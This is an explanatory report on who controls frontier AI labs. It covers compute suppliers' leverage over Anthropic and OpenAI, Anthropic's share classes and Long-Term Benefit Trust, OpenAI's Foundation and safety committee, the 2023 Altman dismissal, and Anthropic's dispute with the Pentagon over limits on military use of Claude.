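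Oracle and Microsoft together account for three quarters of the total. An ownership cap could limit Microsoft's shareholding but would not affect Oracle's position, which rests on a supply contract. These figures cover future spending, however, and do not show which companies supply OpenAI's compute today or how quickly OpenAI could replace them.

The biggest difference from Anthropic is that the public knows less about OpenAI's contracts. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable, but found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's. OpenAI has not yet published a registration statement. Without knowing the notice periods, outsiders cannot tell whether its suppliers could withdraw quickly or whether OpenAI could reduce its payments during a pause. If OpenAI lists in 2027 as it expects, investors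 should learn at least some of these terms.

### Musk's threat to reclaim the compute

When SpaceX first leased its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic in May 2026, Musk publicly wrote that SpaceX could take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the official announcement contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Willison objected that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

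Musk's condition could protect the public if SpaceX used it to cut off a reckless lab, but SpaceX could also use it to punish a lab for refusing a customer, criticising a government or competing too well. Whether the clause exists will matter less from early 2027, because SpaceX can then end the agreements on 90 days' notice, and the reported terms do not require it to give a reason.

Musk, a competitor's chief executive, has used his position in one way, by reviewing Anthropic's safety work before agreeing to rent it chips. He wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that he was "ok leasing Colossus 1" after that. He had previously been a harsh critic of the company, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) takes its title from one of his attacks. No one has reported that he asked for any changes.

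Since then, he has mostly played down the threat. He said SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce, but would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", according to Parameter. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reported that in July he promised not to sabotage Anthropic. These assurances are social media posts and do not bind SpaceX.

### Would a supplier carry out its threat?

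The main reply to worries about compute is that suppliers need the labs too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres, which made the site less useful for training Grok. If SpaceX ended Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, it would lose a great deal of income and get back chips it had struggled to use.

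That argument holds only while SpaceX has no better use for the chips. Google already rents from SpaceX, and if it or another lab would take over Anthropic's share at the same price, SpaceX could drop Anthropic at little cost and slow down a competitor. This is more plausible because compute is scarce, which is also why Anthropic pays so much for short-term capacity.

Google and Amazon get only a few percent of their revenue from Anthropic's contracts, so they could easily do without that income. Their shareholdings give them a much stronger reason not to harm the lab, because cutting off its chips would reduce the value of those holdings. Amazon valued its Anthropic investments at $238.7 billion on 30 September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it.

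A strict ownership cap would weaken this protection, because a supplier with a 1 percent stake has less to lose from hurting the lab than one with 15 percent. But a large stake does not make the supplier care about safety. Amazon would want Anthropic both to survive and to sell as much as possible, so it could press for an earlier release by milder means, such as giving Anthropic's requests for extra chips a lower priority.

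Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion of debt owed by a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In October 2026 it also backed a $63 billion deal to buy more chips for Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). It promised to support the chips' value up to the amount of the most senior loans. Broadcom could lose billions if Anthropic stopped paying, so it is unlikely to cut Anthropic off but has a reason to dislike a long pause.

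Having several suppliers also reduces dependence on any one of them. Anthropic has spent years on software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and manages its compute as "a single, fungible pool". This greatly reduces the time it would need to adapt its models to a different supplier, but it would still have to wait for chips if the other suppliers had none to spare. Anthropic is also starting to lease chips in dedicated data centres. This should make it less dependent on the three clouds, but it will depend more on Broadcom, which will supply many of those chips.

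The long contracts are the least certain protection. They entitle Anthropic to capacity, and probably to damages if a supplier withholds it. But a court case could take years, and a lab that lost its chips would need replacements within a few months. The contracts also do not guarantee that every supplier can deliver. Anthropic warned that some depend on outside financing and that, without it, they might deliver less capacity, deliver it late or charge more.

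The filings and Musk's statements show that suppliers have power over Anthropic. SpaceX will be able to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's compute, Google can defer financing after weak sales, and three cloud providers control sales channels that bring in almost half of Anthropic's revenue. There is no public evidence that any of them has used this power to change a safety decision. The closest available evidence is OpenAI's redacted submission to the CMA about Microsoft.

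The lack of evidence at Anthropic is only mildly reassuring, because the most important of these powers is new. SpaceX, Anthropic's least committed supplier, becomes free to leave when its first period ends in January 2027. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety framework for AI that dramatically speeds up research, which could bring extra safety rules into force. It may therefore have to make difficult safety decisions around the time SpaceX becomes free to leave.

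## Checking who appoints the board and who can change the charter

A supplier can make a safety decision expensive, but a board can dismiss the executives who make it. To find out who has final authority over a lab, an outsider needs to know who elects and removes the directors, whether any board seats are vacant, and who could change the rules for electing directors.

The rules for amending a charter are easy to miss. Suppose Larch's charter lets independent trustees choose four of its seven directors, but shareholders with two thirds of the votes can amend the charter. Investors who reached two thirds could take away the trustees' power, unless the amendment also needed the trustees' consent. A private contract could matter as much as the charter, for example if it required the trustees to pick directors from management's list.

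Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment normally needs approval from the directors and then from the shareholders. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's registration statement describes two classes of shares for investors and three that carry votes but no claim on the company's value.

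| Class | Who holds it | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | Yes | One per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company set up by the founders | No | 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
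| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Only Class A shares are for sale to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compared the structure to that of the New York Times. The Times is the closest parallel to Class T because a family trust elects most of its directors, partly to protect its editorial independence.

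The single Class F share belongs to a company with seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, is not a member (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute Class F (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so the seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the general vote however much stock Anthropic sells.

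The founders can lose this power in two ways. If a majority of them cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A fund with a tenth of the Class A shares would then have a tenth of the total vote, about twice its usual weight. The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days.

Control of the share could become very concentrated before it lapses. Four of the seven founders can direct it today, but if only three remained, two could do so.

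### The seat that decides the majority

Before the listing, investors had their own seat on Anthropic's seven-member board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors with preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, and the trust elected the other four. The founders can now elect all three directors the trust does not choose. Razavi was still on the board in late October 2026, but she will need the founders' support to stay.

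The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control.

One of the trust's four seats is less secure than the others. It is a "designated" seat, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If the trust nominates someone for this seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

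Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle board nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic is one because of the trust's power over its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. A founder and senior executive therefore helps decide whether to challenge the trust's choice.

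In a dispute, the trust can freely choose three directors, the founders can choose three, and the employees may decide who fills the seventh, designated seat. If each group of three voted as a block, any two of the trust's block, the founders' block and the designated director would have the four votes needed to win. Each would have a Banzhaf index of one third, so the designated director would have as much voting power as the trust's other three directors combined. Real directors do not vote this predictably, and Razavi is not a founder. But if the founders and the trust fought over the board, the designated seat would probably decide the result.

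Vacancies can matter even more. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted that the trust's directors first became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, ending that majority after less than seven weeks, and his seat was still empty in late October.

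That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the tie-breaking vote, so his side would have won a three–three split. The registration statement's claim that the trust's directors form a majority of the "authorized members" is correct, but that total includes empty seats.

### Who can overrule the trust

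Long before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the trust agreement could leave the trustees without practical power even if its drafters meant well.

The worry was reasonable, because the agreement was private and the charter gave only part of the answer. loops found that the charter had no provision for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. But AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quoted Anthropic's description of "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large majorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described a supermajority of investors as able to end the trust.

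An ownership cap could have helped at that stage. If ending the trust took, say, 80 percent of the votes, then under a 15 percent cap on voting shares, an investor who wanted to end it would have needed at least five others to agree, though six investors with enough votes between them could still have done it.

The listing appears to have given this power to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On this reading, the founders need employees' votes and cannot use outside investors' votes instead. Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on specified protections, which would give employees a formal way to refuse.

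The protection a staff vote provides depends on the majority required and on who may vote. Management controls hiring and firing, so a company that doubled its workforce in a year could have a very different electorate. Employees who vote against their chief executive would also want a secret ballot.

The ordinary way to amend the charter is harder for either side to use alone. Directors chosen by the trust can refuse to propose an amendment if they have a majority, and the founders can vote one down. The trust would also get a separate vote on a change that harmed the rights of Class T.

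The filing also covers the possibility of someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission gaining the Class T share. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protects the mission less than it seems to, because the new holder could choose directors who interpret those provisions loosely.

If Class F lapses, Class A holders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, and the board will split into three groups elected in different years. If each group contained one of those three seats, an outsider with most of the Class A votes would need three annual elections to win them all, and the trust would still choose the other four directors. A cap on voting shares would then be more useful than it is now, because nobody would hold a permanent majority of the general vote.

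### What a public benefit corporation requires

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects.

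The duty makes it hard for investors to win a lawsuit over lost profits if directors delay a model for safety reasons and the share price falls. But the law does not require the delay. Directors could weigh the same interests, release the model and still comply.

The public cannot enforce the duty either, because only shareholders can sue over the balance the directors strike. At a listed company, they need to hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. That is a tiny stake in a company worth more than $1 trillion, so a campaign group with some wealthy supporters could qualify. It would then have to persuade a judge that the directors had done more than make a debatable choice.

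OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety and security issues. Under the company's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), its charter must require them to consider only the mission when deciding these issues, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".

Suppose Larch's directors expect a four-month delay to cost $2 billion in sales. They should weigh that loss against the danger of releasing the model if they have Anthropic's duty, and ignore it if they have OpenAI's. A director under OpenAI's stricter duty could still support release by arguing that revenue serves the mission by paying for safety research, or that a less careful competitor would win the customers.

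It also matters which decisions count as safety issues. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's earlier restructuring plans, notes that the definition includes everything OpenAI's safety committee does. If a launch date reached the directors as a commercial question without going to the committee, it might be easier to treat as outside the rule.

### OpenAI after the restructuring

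The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has controlled OpenAI's business since the restructuring of October 2025. It owns 26 percent of the company but can appoint and remove every director (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Microsoft held a stake of about the same size after the restructuring but had no right to appoint directors.

The Foundation's special voting stock is called Class N, the same name as an Anthropic stock that has almost no votes. OpenAI's charter protects the Foundation against amendments that would "disproportionately and adversely affect" its rights as the holder of this stock, "including by way of merger". The merger wording is useful because a Delaware company can sometimes use a merger to replace its charter without the separate class vote that an amendment would need.

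This clause protects the Foundation's rights, which do not obviously include the directors' safety duty. If OpenAI wanted to weaken the duty, the main obstacles would be the directors, whom the Foundation chooses, and the company's promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

OpenAI made those promises so that the two officials would not object to the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 concessions in a September 2026 review and considered the mission-only safety duty the most important. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists another promise, that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, will not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

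The committee chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined that board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

Most disputes about a release would start below either board. An internal group of OpenAI staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision and stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. No investor can outvote the committee, but if it does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands.

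Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory" because he saw no sign that the non-profit had ever made the business follow its values. His claim goes too far, since the earlier non-profit board dismissed Altman in 2023, though he returned within days.

Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, was concerned that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. She thought it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two of the Foundation's directors do not sit on the company's board, which reduces this problem, but they cannot outvote the others.

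The promises could also change. Fortune quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement because its structure made it hard to go public at a good price. If they agreed, investors would have changed the lab's safety rules by offering less for its shares, without casting a vote. An ownership cap would not prevent this, and neither would the Foundation's power over directors if the directors agreed that the company needed the money.

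### Labs with a parent or a dominant founder

Alphabet, Google's parent, owns all of Google DeepMind, so DeepMind has no outside shareholders and the charter to check is Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022). Alphabet's management can replace DeepMind's leaders or overrule them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind had tried for years to get a more independent legal structure and failed. A parent with other large businesses can at least afford to delay a model, which a lab that depends on model sales may not be able to do.

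Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the company without a trust. He holds shares with extra votes, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted, and those shares give him a majority of the votes.

| Lab | Who chooses the people in charge | What an outsider could win by buying voting shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four directors and the founders choose three | No seats, as long as Class F lasts and the founders agree |
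| OpenAI | The Foundation chooses all the directors | No seats |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet chooses the lab's leaders | Nothing, because Alphabet owns all the shares |
| Meta | Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders | No seats without his support |

An ownership cap would add little protection at Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta, where outsiders already cannot elect the board. It would force Alphabet to sell most of DeepMind.

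### What the trustees know and how fast they can act

The trust's defenders point out that its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they lose no money if a model is delayed. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, presented the trust as an innovative way to make a company develop AI responsibly. They had advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, so they were not neutral, but the point about money is sound. Almost everyone else with power over the company has a financial stake in it.

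Their expertise is a weaker point. The registration statement describes a body with knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026, the four trustees were:

- Neil Shah, the chair, who works in global health and was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Richard Fontaine, a national security expert
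- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

None of the trust's current members is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation now has Christiano, an expert who was one of the trust's first members.

Choosing directors requires good judgement of people more than technical knowledge. But the trustees also need to notice when a director has accepted a bad technical argument, which requires either technical expertise or advisers who do not report to Anthropic's management. The board's safety and risk committee cannot fully make up for the trustees' lack of expertise. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and neither has a background in AI research.

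The trustees also need information in time to use it. Anthropic's pre-listing charter required the company to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees notified of a transfer would not necessarily learn about a rushed safety test or a planned release.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can stop company decisions. For everyday decisions, it can do so only through the directors it chooses, because the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the registration statement. It is also unclear which decisions reach the directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required executives to leave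 the release of a dangerous model to the board.

Suppose Larch had the same structure, and its chief executive planned to release a model on Friday despite objections from the safety staff. If the trustees heard about it on Wednesday, they could advise against the release and ask their directors to call a meeting. They could also replace directors who refused to help, but not before the release, because finding replacements would take weeks, or longer if a dispute over the designated seat went to a staff vote.

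OpenAI's safety committee is better suited to this case because it can stop the release directly. Anthropic's trust is better suited to slower decisions, such as changing the published safety framework or choosing a chief executive who would not rush a release.

Someone also has to hold the trustees to their purpose. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and the founders helped choose the first group. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". According to Anthropic's lawyers, the early version of the trust agreement gave the power to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. Managers and investors are the most likely to lose money if the trust is overcautious, so they seem more likely to sue the trustees for doing too much than for doing too little.

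OpenAI's structure is stronger here because two public officials can enforce its promises. But they rely heavily on OpenAI for information and have many other cases.

In October, the trust had a vacancy among its own trustees as well as the empty board seat. With four trustees instead of five, its votes could tie even if no one abstained. The trust may have had good reasons to search slowly for a director, but until it found one, it gave up the board majority that was supposed to be its main power.

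### Insulation from investors and commitment to safety

These structures stop an investor from electing the board. The argument for them is that they free a lab's leaders to make safe decisions that investors would dislike, but they also free those leaders to make unsafe ones.

Meta's shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg, whether he wants to hold back a dangerous model or release one. Similarly, Anthropic's Class F stock protects whatever policy most of the founders support.

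Anthropic responds that its founders can be trusted with this power. In its filing, it calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. The best evidence for this is that they created a trust that could outvote them, when they could have kept the whole board. That commitment meant giving up substantial control, although the override and the designated seat have reduced how much they gave up.

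But the founders and employees own shares, so they lose money when a delay hurts the company, as Amazon does. They also face competition. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as playing down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In his account, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and it expects to fall behind competitors if that plan fails. Insiders who believe this could weaken a safety rule without pressure from an investor.

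The trust therefore does more for safety than any other part of Anthropic's structure, because its members are the only people in that structure with neither shares nor jobs at stake. The founders' share mainly keeps outsiders from gaining control. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, people who profit from faster releases can together overrule the trust's members, who do not.

The override is defensible because the trustees choose their own successors and answer to no voters. Without it, a trust that made serious mistakes could damage the company for years. Employees understand the technology, and many joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, so a staff vote is a better check on the trustees than an investor vote would be. It would be better still if it could only replace the trustees with other disinterested people, not reduce the trust's powers.

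Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argued that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The structure has little for outside shareholders who want more caution. If a pension fund worried about lawsuits over a dangerous model and proposed that Anthropic publish its safety test results before every release, the founders could defeat the proposal even if every Class A shareholder voted for it.

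## Testing the safeguards against two disputes

A charter determines who may make a decision, but an outsider can still make that decision too damaging to keep. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days, after Microsoft, which had no vote, offered to hire the staff. In 2026, the US Department of War, which had no vote at Anthropic, blacklisted the company for refusing to drop two limits on how the military could use its models, but Anthropic kept them.

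### Microsoft's position at OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI's non-profit controlled the for-profit company in which Microsoft had invested. The non-profit's directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. The six directors were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people who did not work at OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, Natasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

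Much of the evidence about Microsoft comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the lab of abandoning its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping it do so. The case went to trial in spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that the jurors therefore never reached the question of Microsoft's role. This means the verdict settled nothing about Microsoft's influence. The witnesses testified under oath, but Musk's side selected many of the published documents.

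Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its president, Brad Smith, had told Microsoft's board to expect a return of $92 billion. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. But GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and found that Microsoft did have a veto. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, "Major Decisions" needed approval from the investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. These decisions included mergers, dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure, but the reported examples do not include dismissing the chief executive.

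The Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft could also take part in major decisions that affected its sales of OpenAI's technology and place 20 full-time employees inside the lab. A year earlier, FTC staff had described embedded employees without naming the companies.

The prospect of further investment from Microsoft also mattered. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach that goal to keep Microsoft investing, and OpenAI expanded its sales operation. In January 2023, Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, when he would like ChatGPT's paid version to start, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. These were commercial decisions, but a lab that has hired staff to meet an investor's revenue target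 has more to lose from holding back a model.

The directors had votes but heard much less. Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Altman said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

### From dismissal to return

The directors who did not work at OpenAI asked Sutskever to write down his concerns about Altman. His 52-page memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". One section covered what Altman had said about a colleague's view on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Altman's dismissal therefore had some connection to safety governance, although the board told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid".

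| November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 | The directors tell Murati, by now chief technology officer, that she will be interim chief executive |
| Friday 17 | Murati warns Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board tells Altman. Brockman and several researchers resign |
| Saturday 18 | Microsoft prepares a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues |
| Sunday 19 | Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, replaces Murati. Nadella announces that Microsoft is ready to hire Altman and his team |
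| Monday 20 | More than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to move to Microsoft unless the board resigns |
| Tuesday 21 | Altman and the directors agree on a new board, and OpenAI announces his return |

Microsoft calculated that taking on the staff would cost about $25 billion, mostly because it would have to replace the OpenAI shares they were due to receive. That averages more than $30 million a person.

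On the Tuesday, Altman texted Nadella, Smith and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, about possible directors. They discussed 14 people, according to AI News (2026). Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he had objected to their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board later.

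GeekWire called Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. In the texts, Smith called the economist Larry Summers "too risky", but Summers became a director anyway, which partly supports Nadella's account. Microsoft had influence over the new board but did not control it, because the outgoing directors still had to elect their successors. Microsoft's objections could therefore take effect only through Altman, who was negotiating with those directors.

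Musk's lawyer asked why none of the directors Nadella suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem, GeekWire reported. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". This is a reasonable aim for an investor with $13 billion at stake, but a board that exists to guard a safety mission needs other qualities too.

### Microsoft's offer or the staff's revolt?

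Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much easier to believe. The 700 people would otherwise have had to look for jobs and give up valuable shares. At Microsoft they could have kept their pay and their colleagues, and the company's licence would have let them continue with the same technology. By Judge Kolko's test, the board had good reason to take the threat seriously.

But the revolt began before the offer. By Friday night Brockman and the head of research had resigned, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would follow. Nadella announced the offer two days after the resignations. Altman could probably have raised money for a new company. Courthouse News reported that Nadella worried he would do that, or go to Google or Musk's xAI.

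The staff had a financial motive as well as loyalty. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and few buyers would pay that for a company whose researchers were leaving. The investors had no votes, but they could decline to buy. Calcalist describes the investors as having "revolted". Sutskever testified that he had not been concerned about losing his own shares, which were worth about $5 billion two years later. Even if that is true, it is little evidence of what motivated the other employees.

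The board also weakened its own case. Nadella said he never got a clear explanation of the dismissal. Sutskever later called the process rushed, blamed the directors' inexperience and poor legal advice, and acknowledged that he had relied on Murati's second-hand accounts. If the directors had checked the evidence and published their reasons, they might have kept enough of the staff to resist pressure to reverse the decision.

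They might also have held out if they had been willing to lose the company. Sutskever testified that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. Her position was coherent, since a non-profit set up to make AI safe need not preserve a company that it thinks is making AI dangerous. Sutskever did not think OpenAI had reached that point. He voted to bring Altman back, in what he called "a Hail Mary", because he feared the company would collapse.

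The staff revolt was probably the main cause, and Microsoft's offer made it larger and faster. The evidence isn't enough to fully separate the two effects, because most employees signed the letter after Microsoft had promised them jobs.

An ownership cap would not have stopped Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff, because a company needs no shares in a lab to hire its employees. Google or Amazon could have made the same offer. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to "go to our competition". A cap might even have encouraged Microsoft to hire away OpenAI's staff, since a smaller stake would have left it with less to lose.

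The board kept its legal power throughout. Nobody overruled the dismissal, and Altman came back only when the directors agreed. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman did not regain his until 2024. Altman also had to accept an internal investigation, as Meyer (2023) noted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. But the directors did not have enough support to keep a replacement chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

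### A veto that a cap would have removed

Microsoft's veto over "Major Decisions" became important in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. A Microsoft executive testified that the veto covered this change. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because a large investment led by SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year.

Microsoft's adviser, Morgan Stanley, estimated that OpenAI was worth $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, estimated $353 billion. The eventual deal valued OpenAI at $500 billion and gave Microsoft a 27 percent stake, worth about $135 billion. It also removed the limit on Microsoft's investment returns. Among other concessions, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business.

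The percentage mattered in this case, because if no investor could have supplied more than 15 percent of the money, Microsoft would have needed allies to block the restructuring. But Microsoft would also have supplied only about $180 million of its original $1 billion, and OpenAI would have had to find the other $820 million elsewhere, which would have been hard in 2019. An easier solution would have been to count votes by investor instead of by money, or to leave changes of structure off the list.

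### The limits Anthropic refused to drop

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that he accept the new term within three days, and that Amodei refused on 26 February.

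President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Hegseth's threat put much more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than losing the contract would have. The department's contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, most of which came from businesses. Hegseth said every government contractor would have to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of its business. Anthropic replied that he had no authority over work outside defence contracts. But if customers had believed Hegseth, many could have left before a court ruled.

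Anthropic challenged the designations, which rested on two different laws, in two courts.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The designation was "unlawful retaliation" | The department had "ample support" for finding a security risk |

In California, the judge also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal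 court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Katsas's reasoning matters beyond this contract because a lab that limits how people use a model often has to build the limit into the model, and the ruling lets the department treat the possibility of further limits as a risk in itself. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, one designation of Anthropic had been struck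 down and the other was still in force.

### What Anthropic's backers did

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth around the time of the ultimatum. Citing two people briefed on the meeting, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up. Other investors kept quiet in public. One feared making matters worse, and another said Anthropic had asked for silence, so the lack of public support is weak evidence of disagreement.

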